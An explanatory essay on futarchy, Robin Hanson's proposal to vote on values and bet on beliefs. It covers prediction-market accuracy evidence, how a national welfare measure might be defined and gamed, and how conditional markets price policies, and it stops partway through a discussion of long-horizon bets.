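# Futarchy and other institutions that vote on values and bet on beliefs

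## Splitting the choice of goals from the forecast of results

Futarchy is a proposed form of government in which voters and their representatives set the country's goals, and betting markets determine which policies would achieve them. The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, devised and named the idea. No national government has adopted it.

The design depends on separating what the country should want from what a policy would do, and ordinary politics tends to blur the two. Suppose a parliament is debating whether to cut the tariff on imported steel. One member opposes the cut because she cares more about jobs in steel towns than about cheaper cars. Another opposes it because he believes it would not make cars cheaper. Good evidence that cars would get cheaper ought to change his vote but might well not change hers. Elections do not separate these two kinds of reason. The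 Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, points out that elected leaders represent both values about what to do and beliefs about how to do it, so a voter who likes a candidate's goals has to accept the candidate's economics as well.

Hanson would give the two questions to different people. Elected representatives would define a formal measure of national welfare, something like an improved GDP, and manage its measurement after the fact. Speculators would bet on how proposed policies would affect that number. Under the basic rule of government in *Futarchy* (Hanson, 2000), a proposal becomes law when betting market estimates clearly show that it would raise expected national welfare. In the steel case, the representatives would already have settled how much jobs and prices count. Traders would bet on welfare with and without the cut through conditional bets, which the market cancels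 if the country does not take that option. If the estimate with the cut were clearly higher, the country would cut the tariff. Hanson calls the scheme ideologically neutral because it could lead to extreme socialism or to a state that does almost nothing, depending on what voters ask for and what speculators think would deliver it.

### What a price of 70 cents means

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payment depends on a future event. The standard contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. For example, a contract on whether unemployment will be below 4% in December might trade at $0.70. If the true chance is 70%, such contracts pay 0.7 × $1 + 0.3 × $0 = $0.70 on average, so neither buyer nor seller expects to gain at that price. This is why people read a price of $0.70 as a probability of about 70%.

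A trader who thinks the chance is 80% values the contract at $0.80, so she expects to make ten cents on each one she buys at $0.70, and her buying pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% can take the other side. He pays $0.30 for a contract that pays $1 if unemployment stays at 4% or above, values it at $0.40, and expects the same ten cents. His trades push the price down. Each has a reason to keep trading until the price reaches their own estimate or they have staked as much as they are willing to risk. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) treats the price as an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by the money behind each belief, but notes that the exact link between price and belief depends on how beliefs and stakes are distributed.

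Two contracts from the American midterm elections of November 2026 show why a single result is weak evidence of whether a market price was accurate. On Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, the Democrat Sherrod Brown's chance of winning Ohio's Senate seat reached 70.3% two days before the vote, and he won, according to WVXU's *Prediction markets, polls took different paths to the right answers* (2026). In South Carolina, Kalshi and the blockchain-based exchange Polymarket both implied a 70% chance for the Republican Darline Graham on the afternoon of election day, but she lost, as *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reported. Prices can be tested by checking whether events priced at 70% happen about seven times in ten, a property that statisticians call calibration.

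Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested whether prices match probabilities using 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi's sports prices were close to calibrated in the last two days before a result, but political prices were too close to 50% at almost every horizon. A political contract trading at 70 cents a week before the result corresponded to a chance of roughly 83%. Treating the price as a probability is therefore more accurate for some subjects than for others, though someone who knows the usual distortion can correct for it.

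### Hanson's three assumptions

Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the academic paper behind the proposal, says that futarchy looks attractive to anyone who accepts three claims:

1. Democracies fail largely because they do not pool enough of the information that is available.
2. Speculative markets are the best general institution we know for pooling information.
3. It is feasible, after the fact, to tell rich and happy nations from poor and miserable ones.

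The argument for betting markets starts with bad policies, meaning those that hurt most voters. Suppose voters would have rejected such a policy had they all known this, and someone did know or could have found out. The failure was then that this knowledge did not reach the people deciding. A market pays people who have or can find such knowledge to come forward, provided that someone can later settle the bets by reporting how the nation fared. It cannot pool knowledge that nobody has or could acquire.

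For the claim about democracies, Hanson cites surveys in which only 29% of American adults could name their congressman and 24% could identify the First Amendment. He does not think that ignorance alone settles the matter, because voters could in theory get by with very little knowledge if they rewarded incumbents when their own lives went well, and random mistakes could cancel out in a large electorate. But the evidence suggests that people do not vote that selfishly, and the public disagrees with economists in systematic ways, for instance over foreign aid and corporate downsizing, with better-educated people leaning towards the economists' side. On tariffs and immigration, he argues, policy often follows public opinion instead of expert opinion. He also points to the enormous differences in growth between nations, including between democracies, and finds it hard to imagine governments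 adopting bad policies nearly as often if everybody knew that they were bad.

That last step is weaker than the rest. Hanson himself lists failures of commitment and coordination among the causes of bad policy. A steel tariff might survive even if its overall cost were common knowledge, because the steel firms that gain care a great deal and the car buyers who lose hardly notice. Poor information may still be the underlying cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* describes critics who argue that ill-informed and apathetic citizens let special interests spread their costs over everyone else. On either account, it is unclear how much bad policy better forecasts would prevent.

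Hanson argues against putting experts in charge because they might serve their own interests rather than everyone else's, and because soon after coming to power they would no longer be the relevant experts. He expects similar problems if they are given an official advisory role. A market doesn't require a list of experts, because people who know they lack expertise stay out, and those who wrongly think they have it lose money until they stop.

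Futarchy needs a measure of national welfare to settle bets, but that measure does not have to isolate the effect of any one policy. Hanson illustrates that welfare can be measured by noting that people in Sweden are, on average, more satisfied with their lives than people in Ethiopia. Nobody doubts this, but the gap between those countries is vastly larger than the gap between a country with a steel tariff and the same country without one. Hanson's design implicitly answers this objection, because the measure used to settle bets can reflect the combined effects of all policies and luck. Traders have the difficult task of estimating the tariff's effect beforehand, and much of the later criticism of futarchy concerns whether they can do it.

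### The evidence that markets forecast well

Hanson argued that speculative markets should be judged against other institutions facing the same question. He did not claim that prices are perfect, and he conceded that long-run swings in stock prices may include bubbles. But he could point to several cases where markets did better than the alternatives. Racetrack odds improved on the predictions of racetrack experts, and orange juice futures improved on the government's weather forecasts for Florida. Betting markets on US presidential elections came closer to the result than major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. At Hewlett-Packard, a market in the company's printer sales beat the official forecast six times out of eight.

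The election markets won about three comparisons in four, but the 596 polls can cover only a small number of presidential elections, and a market that leaned the right way in one of them would have beaten many polls at once. A poll also records how people intend to vote on the day they answer, which is not quite a forecast. At Hewlett-Packard, a coin would win six or more times out of eight about one time in seven, so Hanson's shorter manifesto is generous in saying that the market beat the company's forecasts "consistently". Hanson also acknowledged that no study had directly compared market estimates with those of academic-style institutions, which are the obvious rival when a government wants advice.

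He also explained how a market could beat polls even though both draw on the same fallible people. In a study of election betting, traders as a whole showed the usual biases, such as expecting their favourite to win. The traders who posted the offers that others accepted were much less biased. They invested twice as much as the others and made one sixth as many errors. On this account, a small group of careful people with money at stake sets the price, and the other traders have little effect on it.

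Crane and Strumpf tested that explanation on Kalshi's trading records from the month before the 2024 election, supplied by the exchange. The traders were very different from the electorate, as 86% were male and half were under 30. Yet Kalshi's prices were more accurate than every poll-based model in the presidential race nationally, in the seven battleground states and in nineteen Senate races. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For the national race, four market-based forecasters scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of the places where they lived.

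This is a harder test than Hanson's, because models that correct and combine polls forecast much better than raw polls. But the evidence is weaker than the word "every" implies. The national race was one event. The models' scores of 0.241 to 0.252 mean that they hovered around even odds, and the markets' scores match a steady forecast of 57% to 59% for Donald Trump. Had he narrowly lost, the ranking would have flipped. In the 24 House districts on which Kalshi opened contracts, six days before the vote and with under $250,000 traded in total, FiveThirtyEight's model beat the market, 0.192 to 0.241. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) gives less flattering figures for the share of 2024 markets that pointed the right way, with Kalshi at 78%, Polymarket at 67% and the much smaller exchange PredictIt ahead of both. The exchanges' own claims are of little help. After the 2026 midterms Kalshi said it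 had called 98% of the races decided so far, but UA.News' *Kalshi claims 98% accuracy in US election forecasts* cites Ross Dalke, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, as cautioning that many of those races were easy to predict.

Futarchy would ask traders questions closer to inflation and unemployment than to elections. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper in which Kalshi's forecasts of inflation and unemployment were about as accurate as the Bloomberg consensus of professional forecasters. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) identified 6,797 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket as potentially useful to someone other than gamblers. Their accuracy improved until early 2025 but has not improved since, even as the platforms grew enormously on sports betting. This evidence supports the view that market prices can match or beat the alternatives on questions that come up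 often and resolve soon. It is much less informative about whether markets are the best institution for questions such as the long-run effect of a tariff.

### Where the idea came from

Futarchy grew out of a broader scheme that Hanson, in *Idea Futures*, dates to the autumn of 1988. People would bet on disputed questions of every kind, and the odds would serve as the best available consensus. At first he had in mind the topics of punditry and public debate. At Caltech in the 1990s, he learned the standard way to calculate the value of information, which depends on whether it would change someone's decision. In *My Best Idea* (2026), a post on his blog, he recalls asking where markets would add the most value by that standard and concluding that they should estimate the outcomes of particular choices.

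Hanson (1996) posted *Policy Markets* on 25 April 1996, using a presidential election as an example. Traders would price the chance of a war if Bill Clinton won and if he did not, so that voters could compare the two. His 1999 article "Decision Markets" supplied the general name for a set of conditional markets, one for each option. The futarchy manifesto appeared in August 2000. Hanson made the longer paper public that year and revised it several times, but, as he notes on Overcoming Bias, it was formally published only in 2013, in the *Journal of Political Philosophy*. The paper contains no formal model or statistical test. Hanson calls his approach engineering. He lists thirty-three design issues that people had raised and proposes a specific design meant to deal with many of them.

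### Between epistemic democracy and epistocracy

A related position in political philosophy, epistemic democracy, holds that part of what justifies democracy is its tendency to reach correct decisions. *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges* (Schwartzberg 2015) describes it as a cluster of arguments for the wisdom of the many. The best known uses the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided each voter is more likely right than wrong, votes sincerely and judges independently. If 1,001 such voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. Critics reply that real voters' judgments are far from independent.

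Epistocracy gives more political power to people judged more knowledgeable. The philosopher David Estlund coined the term, but the idea goes back to Plato's philosopher-kings. John Stuart Mill defended a mild version in which everyone gets a vote and the better educated get several. Estlund objects that any test of expertise will probably select people of similar background, whose shared biases will then shape policy.

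Futarchy borrows from both epistemic democracy and epistocracy. Hanson agrees with epistemic democrats that we should judge a form of government partly by whether its decisions turn out well, but he doubts that voting is a good way to settle matters of fact, so he keeps it for choosing goals. Like the epistocrats, he wants to give knowledgeable people more influence over policy, but under futarchy nobody examines or appoints them. Anyone may trade, and traders have no more say than other citizens over what the country should want. Traders who repeatedly forecast badly lose money they could have used to influence later prices, whereas Mill's graduates would keep their extra votes however often they were wrong.

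The comparison with Mill does not entirely favour futarchy. Influence over a price grows with the size of the stake, so a rich trader who is wrong can keep betting after a poorer trader who is right has run out of money. The traders may also be as narrow a group as Estlund feared, as Kalshi's young and mostly male traders were in 2024. Crane and Strumpf argue that this did not bias the price, because the heavy traders were betting to make money and not to express their politics. But their evidence comes from election bets, which could do very little to change the result. Under futarchy the price would determine the policy, so a trader who stood to gain from a steel tariff might bet in its favour even when expecting to lose money on the bet.

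## Writing the public's goals down as a number

Under futarchy, elected representatives would be responsible only for the welfare measure W and would no longer vote on policies such as tariffs or hospital budgets. Their bills would mostly define W and name the agencies that calculate it. Hanson thinks such a legislature could be slower and less expert than today's, because he assumes that values change more slowly than beliefs about policy and take less expertise to judge.

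Hanson is less sure that it would be stable. In theory, a majority can usually find an alternative it prefers to any given proposal, so a legislature could keep changing W without ever settling. This seldom happens in real democracies, but he suspects that voters' ignorance may be part of the reason, in which case better-informed voters would make the problem worse. He therefore leans towards large legislatures whose members serve staggered terms.

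### The simplest formula

The simplest definition Hanson offers is an average, over the indefinite future, of the square root of each year's GDP, discounted at a few percent a year. If r is the discount rate and GDPₜ is GDP t years from now, that comes to

W = k × r × [√GDP₀ + (1 − r)√GDP₁ + (1 − r)²√GDP₂ + …]

where k is a constant that keeps W between 0 and 1. Multiplying by r makes the yearly weights add up to one.

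Because of the square root, each extra dollar counts for less as the country gets richer. Raising GDP from 100 to 121 adds 1 to the root, but another 21 adds only about 0.9. The square root also favors safer policies. A policy with even odds of a GDP of 64 or 144 gives 104 on average, but the roots, 8 and 12, average 10, the same score as a guaranteed GDP of 100.

The discount rate sets how much the future counts. At 3% the weight on a year halves about every 23 years, and at 5% it halves in less than 14. Both rates are "a few percent", yet the choice between them can decide which policy wins. Suppose GDP is 100 and the country can afford only one of two policies. A tax cut would raise GDP to 104.04 at once and for good. A school-building programme would lower it to 98.01 for twenty years and then raise it to 110.25 for good. The root is 10.2 throughout with the tax cut, and 9.9 followed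 by 10.5 with the schools. The first twenty years carry 46% of the total weight at 3%, and 64% at 5%. Leaving out the constant k, the scores are:

| Policy | W at 3% | W at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Tax cut | 10.20 | 10.20 |
| Schools | 10.23 | 10.12 |

Which policy wins depends on whether the rate is above or below about 3.4%. Even if traders agreed exactly on what each policy would do to GDP, the legislature's choice of rate would still determine the result.

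An average over the indefinite future is awkward to administer, since agencies would have to keep publishing W under every definition the legislature had ever used. Hanson suggests that W could instead cover the next twenty years and give some weight to welfare as the government officially defines it at the end of that period. This is easier to run, but traders would be betting partly on the values of a future legislature.

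### Adding what GDP leaves out

A richer formula takes the square root of each group's GDP and adds up the results, weighted by group. The groups could be regions, ethnic groups, age bands or income bands. Suppose the steel towns produce 100 and the rest of the country 900, and cutting the steel tariff would change these figures to 96.04 and 918.09. National GDP would rise by about 14. The square root would fall from 10 to 9.8 for the steel towns and rise from 30 to 30.3 for the rest of the country, so with equal weights W rises by 0.1 and the tariff is cut. If the legislature gives the steel towns double weight, W falls by 0.1 and the tariff stays in place. A member of parliament who cares most about jobs in steel towns would therefore campaign for that weight. Hanson accepts that group weights could produce affirmative action or discrimination. He would even use them to buy off groups powerful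 enough to overthrow the government, rather than through the direct payments and pork-barrel projects they might otherwise extract.

Legislators could also add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality, culture and happiness, including things that are hard to measure. For the beauty of city centres, Hanson proposes that several independent commissions rank cities around the world, with the median ranking going into W. One objection is that a teacher whose pay depends on test scores will neglect whatever the tests miss. Hanson replies that schools hesitate to pay teachers by vaguer measures because teachers dislike gambling with their salaries and because nobody can see how hard they work. Traders are nearly indifferent to risk and nobody needs to monitor their effort, so a noisy measure does little harm. This reply is right about random noise, but it does not cover errors that a policy can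 push in one direction.

It is harder to decide how much people abroad and people not yet born should count. Hanson tentatively suggests a weight of 10% for any person anywhere, and 50% for allies, possible children and likely immigrants and emigrants. He thinks changes in population may be among the hardest parts of W to settle. If the square root applied person by person, an extra dollar going to someone with a hundredth of a citizen's income would, before weighting, add ten times as much to the score as a dollar going to the citizen. Even at a 10% weight, that foreigner's dollar would count exactly as much as the citizen's, and traders might well favour very large transfers abroad, which voters might not expect.

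Legislators would need to discover such consequences before a market acted on them. Hanson would have them start with GDP and change it piece by piece. Supporters of a change would point to real or imagined cases where the new formula chose better than the old one, and opponents would point to cases where it chose worse. He also describes a suggestion by Peter McCluskey that legislators first agree on a large set of hypothetical choices between national outcomes. Juries or the legislature would later decide a few of these, picked at random. Meanwhile, private groups would propose formulas, and the government would adopt the one that speculators expected to match those decisions most often.

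A single stadium would not noticeably change a national measure of welfare. Small decisions would need narrower measures, so Hanson would let the national market approve general rules, such as one that has the government build any stadium traders expect to raise regional welfare. For monetary policy, he sketches a score that adds up GDP growth over the next forty quarters and subtracts unemployment, inflation, and a penalty for sharp changes in any of the three.

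### Letting citizens score their own lives

Ralph Merkle, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, objects that the legislators who define W are still chosen by ordinary voting, with all its faults. In *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (2016), he proposes instead asking every citizen once a year to rate the past year from 0 to 1. The average rating is that year's welfare. W for any year is 5% of that year's welfare plus 95% of the next year's W, so W is a discounted average whose weights fade over roughly twenty years. Lowering the 5% makes traders look further ahead.

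Merkle also has to decide who belongs in the average. People who die stay in it, with a score they chose while alive. He expects most to choose a score close to 0, so keeping people alive would usually raise the average. He leaves decisions about births and new members to the market, where they would be approved if traders expected them to improve the lives of existing members. A child's own prospects would not count in that decision.

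In *Merkle's Futarchy*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that citizens would have a reason to score their year dishonestly. Someone whose year was a 0.4 and who wants the government to change course moves the average further by reporting 0. Almost everyone would end up reporting 0 or 1, and the survey would become a vote on whether life has been good lately, which he thinks would invite strong emotional distortions. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a related problem in *Questions about Futarchy*, after reading Hanson's paper. People who oppose the government may tell a pollster they are unhappy to make a point, and the political scientist Joe Bafumi had found this pattern in what people reported about their own finances. Hanson conceded in the comments that happiness surveys could have this problem. It therefore also applies to his own suggestion of including happiness in W,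 though happiness would be one item among many there.

Hanson also objects that Merkle lets the market change nearly everything, including the judges and perhaps W itself. Merkle finds it hard to justify banning a switch to a new measure if traders expect the switch to improve results on the old one. Hanson fears that a market could approve rules that make its own later decisions look good. In his own design, the market cannot change the definition of W, the voting rules or the courts.

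### A goal for the next century or two

Since late 2024 Hanson has argued for giving W a distant and ambitious component. He worries about what he calls cultural drift, in which rival cultures no longer weed out harmful habits because the world increasingly shares one culture. He counts falling fertility among the results. In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, on Overcoming Bias, he suggests putting perhaps 30% of the weight on a "sacred" goal that a collapsing civilisation could not reach, such as having a million people living in space, measured by the date this happens. The rest of the weight would be split among peace, income, respect and leisure. He expects people to take pride in suffering for a sacred goal, but to abandon an ordinary one once it demands large sacrifices.

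The date is easy to check and hard to fake, which makes it a better target than a happiness survey. But it is still a proxy, and a government might bring it forward by taking resources from everything else that keeps a civilisation going. The other 70% of W would have to prevent that. In polls that compared sixteen scenarios for dealing with cultural drift, Hanson's preferred one came last when he added up the scores, as he reports in *Prioritizing Concrete Proposals*, on Overcoming Bias. He favours it because he sees a clear route from adopting it to solving the problem.

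### When W is wrong

The more that depends on a number, the more people will try to manipulate it. Hanson recalls the proverbial Soviet factory whose managers were rewarded by the ton for making nails, so they produced a few enormous ones. To prevent outright corruption, he proposes having several agencies collect similar data and using the median of their results. If there are five agencies and three are honest, the median always falls within the range of the honest answers. The median does not help if all five rely on the same faulty tax records.

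Hanson adds that a cheat who wanted to bias a decision would have to commit to distorting W if the bill passed but not if it failed. He would also need a fortune to bet with, or a way to convince rich traders of his plan without alerting the authorities. These obstacles apply more to a lone swindler than to a ministry. Without any conspiracy, traders could foresee that officials would make their own reform look better in the figures they collect, and the traders would raise their bets on it accordingly.

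A policy can also change what the agencies record. Traders' profits depend on the published figure, so they would back a bill that raised W on paper without making anyone better off. Hanson therefore bars markets from approving bills that substantially and systematically change how agencies measure welfare. If a treaty committed two countries to value each other's welfare, he would let the market decide on the practical terms and the legislature decide on the change to W.

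That rule does not cover policies that exploit gaps in the measurement without changing it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. GDP includes paid childcare but not care by parents, so a law that led neighbours to pay each other to mind each other's children would raise GDP without improving anybody's care. Hanson agrees that decisions would magnify errors of this kind, because a policy can raise W either by raising real welfare or by widening the gap between real and measured welfare. He answers that companies manage similar problems when they set targets for salespeople and plant managers, and that any government that learns from crude statistics runs the same risk.

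The damage this does depends on the kind of error. If the real effects of bills and the errors in measuring them are independent and follow bell curves of equal width centred on zero, then on average half the apparent gain from an approved bill is real, which is tolerable. The harm is greater when a bill raises W by sacrificing something that W omits. If W contained only GDP, traders might well approve a compulsory sixty-hour week. Companies usually have a manager who can overrule an absurd result, but under futarchy's basic rule the bill becomes law unless a court or another market stops it.

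Legislators could also misuse W. A member who wants a road could add a term that is large if the road exists and zero otherwise, and traders would have to agree that building it raises W. Hanson would let courts strike out such terms, and he hopes the public would find them scandalous. At worst, he says, the country would return to something like ordinary democracy. But he also allows W to include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, such as violations of rights. A court would then have to decide whether a term for the number of steelworkers reflects attachment to a way of life or is a way to impose a tariff. It might also have to decide whether a term for having a million people in space reflects a goal or is a way to require a space programme.

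Hanson proposes a second market to guard against honest mistakes. A bill passes if traders clearly expect it to raise W as defined today, unless traders in the second market clearly expect it to lower W as defined a year later. In the childcare example, someone who spots the flaw bets that legislators will add unpaid care to W within the year and that the law will look harmful under the new definition. If other traders agree, the price in the second market falls, which blocks the law before it does any damage. This can happen before legislators change the definition, because traders only need to expect the change.

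The veto works only for mistakes that legislators will recognise and correct within the year, so it does not protect against errors that most of them share or that take a decade to show. Hanson concedes that it would give extra power to representatives with private knowledge of coming changes to W. Before an election, it could also defeat a bill that conflicted with the opposition's values while the government still held its majority, if traders expected the opposition to win and rewrite W.

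### Whether values and beliefs can be separated

All these remedies assume that legislators can put values into W and leave beliefs to traders. Hanson's colleague, the economist Tyler Cowen, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007), "I don't think values and beliefs can be so easily separated." Cowen also values democracy more for maintaining public morale and cohesion than for finding the best policies. He said he would bet against futarchy succeeding even if a country adopted it.

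Cowen did not explain the argument in detail, but a reader's comment on *Futarchy Futurism*, on Overcoming Bias, gives an example. Hanson had polled people on long-term goals that a world government might adopt, and one was to stop global warming. The reader pointed out that people want this only because they expect warming to have bad effects, and whether it will is for the traders to judge. Hanson could reply that legislators should put the effects themselves, such as deaths and lost harvests, into W. That works here, but ultimate goals are often too distant or too vague to measure, so legislators have to choose something measurable that they believe accompanies them. GDP is in W because people believe that richer countries are better off. The goal of a million people in space is there because Hanson believes that a collapsing civilisation could not achieve it, and he suggests using test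 markets to choose the goal and its weight.

Attitudes to risk are harder to capture, but the formula has to include them because the basic rule passes any bill that raises expected W. Suppose GDP is 100, and a bill would probably raise it to 110.25 but might cause a disaster that cut it to 1. If W is the square root of GDP, the score is 10 without the bill, 10.5 if the bill works and 1 if it fails, so the bill passes if the chance of disaster is below about one in 19. If W is 1 − 1/GDP, the score is 0.99 without the bill, about 0.991 if it works and 0 if it fails, so the bill passes only if the chance is below about one in 1,070. Under both formulas each extra dollar counts for less, and both rank every certain level of GDP in the same order. To choose between them, legislators have to ask voters which gambles they would accept, as well as which outcomes they prefer.

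In principle this still fits Hanson's proposal. Voters decide how bad a collapse would be compared with a missed boom, traders estimate the odds, and the expected score combines the two. But it is hard to find out what voters value. A voter who rejects a one-in-2,000 risk of collapse may think collapse is terrible enough to justify that, or she may not believe the figure, and she would vote the same way in either case.

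Legislators might not trust the figure either. With the square root, a disaster risk of one in 1,000 lowers the expected score by about 0.1%, which ordinary noise in the price could hide. A sensible legislature might therefore choose a more cautious W. Its statement of what the public wants would then contain a belief about how reliable markets are, and traders could not correct that belief. Hanson suggests including in W official estimates of the risk of disasters that would leave nobody to settle the bets, so part of the measure would itself be a forecast.

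The discount rate can also be understood in two ways. Merkle treats it as a rough allowance for our growing uncertainty about the future, whereas in Hanson's formula it is one of the things legislators choose. If it stands for uncertainty, the country counts uncertainty twice, because traders have already allowed for it in their bets. Prices also reflect some of the traders' own preferences. People pay less for an asset that does well when everyone is already rich, and Hanson would try to adjust W to cancel this out.

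Cowen is therefore right that no formula can contain only values. But futarchy can work without one that does, provided that legislators define W and leave the forecasting to traders. Legislators have to commit to W before they know every bill it will favour. A member who wants to keep the steel tariff has to argue openly for extra weight on steel towns, and gains nothing by claiming that the tariff makes cars cheaper. Beliefs will still get into W, but anyone can read the formula and challenge them.

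Separating values from beliefs works best where people already agree on what to measure. In his criticism of Merkle, Hanson says he is much more comfortable with measures tied to an organisation's purpose, such as attendance for a conference or the number of people helped for a charity. Cowen held a fairly similar view, that futarchy could succeed only on a "very partial basis". The separation is weakest for a national welfare measure W that has to cover rare disasters and the distant future, because the choice of formula then depends most on beliefs that nobody can check in time.

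## How conditional bets put a price on a policy

Once legislators have defined W, traders have to supply two forecasts of it for every bill, one if the bill passes and one if it doesn't. But the country will either cut the steel tariff or keep it, so the agencies can measure W in only one of those cases. Hanson's solution is to let people bet on W in both cases and cancel the bets on the case that doesn't happen.

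### Splitting a dollar into contracts

Hanson begins with a bank that takes no risk. For $1 it issues a pair of contracts, one paying $1 if the Democrats win an election and the other paying $1 if they don't. Exactly one of them will pay, so the dollar always covers the payout. The bank can also split a dollar using any quantity W that will turn out to be between 0 and 1, because a contract that pays $W and one that pays $(1 − W) together always pay exactly $1.

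Splitting by the decision as well produces four contracts from each dollar. If N stands for cutting the tariff and Q for keeping it, they pay as follows:

| Contract | If the country cuts the tariff | If it keeps the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $W if N | $W | nothing |
| Pays $(1 − W) if N | $(1 − W) | nothing |
| Pays $W if Q | nothing | $W |
| Pays $(1 − W) if Q | nothing | $(1 − W) |

The first two together amount to a contract that pays $1 if N. Traders in the N market exchange "pays $W if N" for some fraction of "pays $1 if N", and that fraction is the price. Suppose they put the chance of a cut at 40% and expect W to average 0.62 in the cases where it happens. Then "pays $1 if N" is worth 40 cents, "pays $W if N" is worth 0.4 × 0.62 = 24.8 cents, and the fraction is 24.8 ÷ 40 = 0.62. If the chance of a cut falls to 10%, the two contracts are worth 10 cents and 6.2 cents, and the fraction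 is still 0.62. In general,

price = p(N) × E[W | N] ÷ p(N) = E[W | N]

so people who disagree about whether the cut will happen can still agree on the price. What traders expect W to be in the cases where the country cuts the tariff need not match the effect of the cut itself, and critics of futarchy have made much of that gap.

### One trader's bet

Suppose the price is 0.62 in the N market and 0.60 in the Q market, and a trader believes that W would average 0.65 after a cut. She pays the bank $620 for 620 contracts that pay $1 if N and 620 that pay $1 if Q. She exchanges the N contracts for 1,000 contracts that pay $W if N, and keeps the Q contracts.

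| What happens | She receives | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| The country cuts the tariff and W is 0.65 | $650 | +$30 |
| The country cuts the tariff and W is 0.55 | $550 | −$70 |
| The country keeps the tariff | $620 | $0 |

An exchange could reach the same result without the four contracts. She would agree to pay $620 for an asset worth $1,000 × W, and the exchange would cancel the deal and return her money if the tariff stayed. The Ethereum Foundation (2014) described futarchy this way, with one market for accepting a proposal and one for rejecting it. With the four contracts, though, a single deposit can back a bet on each side of the decision, because she can use the 620 contracts that pay $1 if Q in the Q market.

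The refund protects her but weakens her reason to trade. If the chance of a cut is 40%, she expects to make 40% of $30, or $12. If it is 1%, she expects 30 cents and may not bother. Hanson concedes that people profit little from supporting unlikely proposals, but replies that someone with an unpopular insight can use it to bet on bills that do pass, or can try the idea first on a smaller scale.

### When one price is clearly higher

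The country adopts N if the estimate of E[W | N] is clearly higher than the estimate of E[W | Q], and otherwise keeps the status quo. Hanson's most concrete test for "clearly" uses the bid, which is the highest price anyone is offering to pay, and the ask, which is the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell. One price is clearly higher if its bid stays above the other market's ask for 90% of the last week before the decision. If the N market has a bid of 0.62 and the Q market has an ask of 0.60, the cut is passing the test at that moment. It has to pass for about 151 of the week's 168 hours, so a burst of buying on the final afternoon is not enough.

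In *Futarchy Details*, a later blog post, Hanson suggests replacing the fixed test with a statistical one. An analyst would model each price as a true estimate plus noise, fit the model to the trading record, and approve the bill only if the gap at the end is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The post also describes how a good bill can fail because everyone expects it to pass. Suppose the tariff cut would raise W from 0.60 to 0.62, but traders think that if it fails this month, it has a 90% chance of passing soon afterwards. The Q market price is then about 0.618, because the country will probably cut the tariff anyway, and the gap shrinks from 2 cents to 0.2. Hanson's remedy is to use the markets first to decide on a commitment not to adopt the cut for a long time if it fails in the next round. Traders can see that this commitment makes the next round matter, so he expects both the commitment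 and the cut to show large gaps.

### Why small policies disappear in the noise

The 2-cent gap in the steel example is unrealistically large. If W is proportional to the square root of GDP, raising it from 0.60 to 0.62 requires a permanent increase in GDP of almost 7%. A tariff cut might more plausibly add 0.1%, which is $30 billion a year in a country with a GDP of $30 trillion. That would raise W to 0.6003. A stadium that added $30 million a year would raise W by 0.0000003.

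Prices are never that exact. Hanson notes that chance affects who trades what and when, so he requires a clear difference between the two prices. If bids and asks are one cent apart in both markets, the prices have to differ by more than a cent to pass his 90% test, so a bill would have to raise GDP permanently by about 3.4%, which few laws do. Traders also have little reason to make the prices more accurate. Someone who spots that the cut is underpriced by 0.0003 and buys 1,000 contracts expects to make 30 cents, but if W typically lands 0.05 away from the forecast, the bet will usually win or lose about $50.

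Legislators could stretch the scale. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, shows how to turn any measured quantity into a number between 0 and 1 by choosing a floor and a ceiling:

scaled value = (measured value − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

with anything below the floor counting as 0 and anything above the ceiling as 1. Suppose the square root of GDP is now 10, and legislators set the floor at 9 and the ceiling at 11. A 1% rise in GDP then raises W from 0.50 to about 0.525, which is easy to see. But a collapse that halved GDP would now score the same as a 19% fall, so traders would have no reason to worry about the difference. Stretching the scale also magnifies every swing in W that has nothing to do with the bill, so the trader's odds don't improve.

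Hanson answers that many small changes add up. Fifty tariff cuts worth 0.1% each would together raise GDP by about 5% and W by about 1.5 cents, enough to pass. But a bundle can hide bad items. If forty of the cuts each raised GDP by 0.15% and the other ten each lowered it by 0.1%, the bill would look much the same to traders. A later bill to undo the ten bad cuts would raise W by only a third of a cent, so it would fail.

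The alternative is to delegate to a narrower measure, as in Hanson's rule for stadiums. Regional welfare is still too broad. In a region with a GDP of $30 billion, the $30 million stadium adds 0.1%, so regional welfare moves as little as national welfare did for the steel tariff. The stadium's own profit works much better. On a scale from a $50 million loss to a $50 million gain, breaking even scores 0.50 and a $30 million profit scores 0.80. Profit leaves out traffic and noise, but Hanson would also allow a cost-benefit calculation made after the stadium opens.

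Delegation still has to start in the national market. A hundred such stadiums would add only 0.01% to GDP, so a rule covering only stadiums could never produce a clear gap in prices. The first delegation would have to be broad, perhaps covering all public construction, and it would carry over any faults in the narrower measures.

### Money that earns a return while it waits

A welfare measure that looks decades ahead also ties up traders' money for decades. Suppose our trader's $620 bet settles after twenty years and pays in cash. She makes $30 if she is right, but the same money in a fund returning 5% a year would earn about $1,025, so hardly anyone would make that bet.

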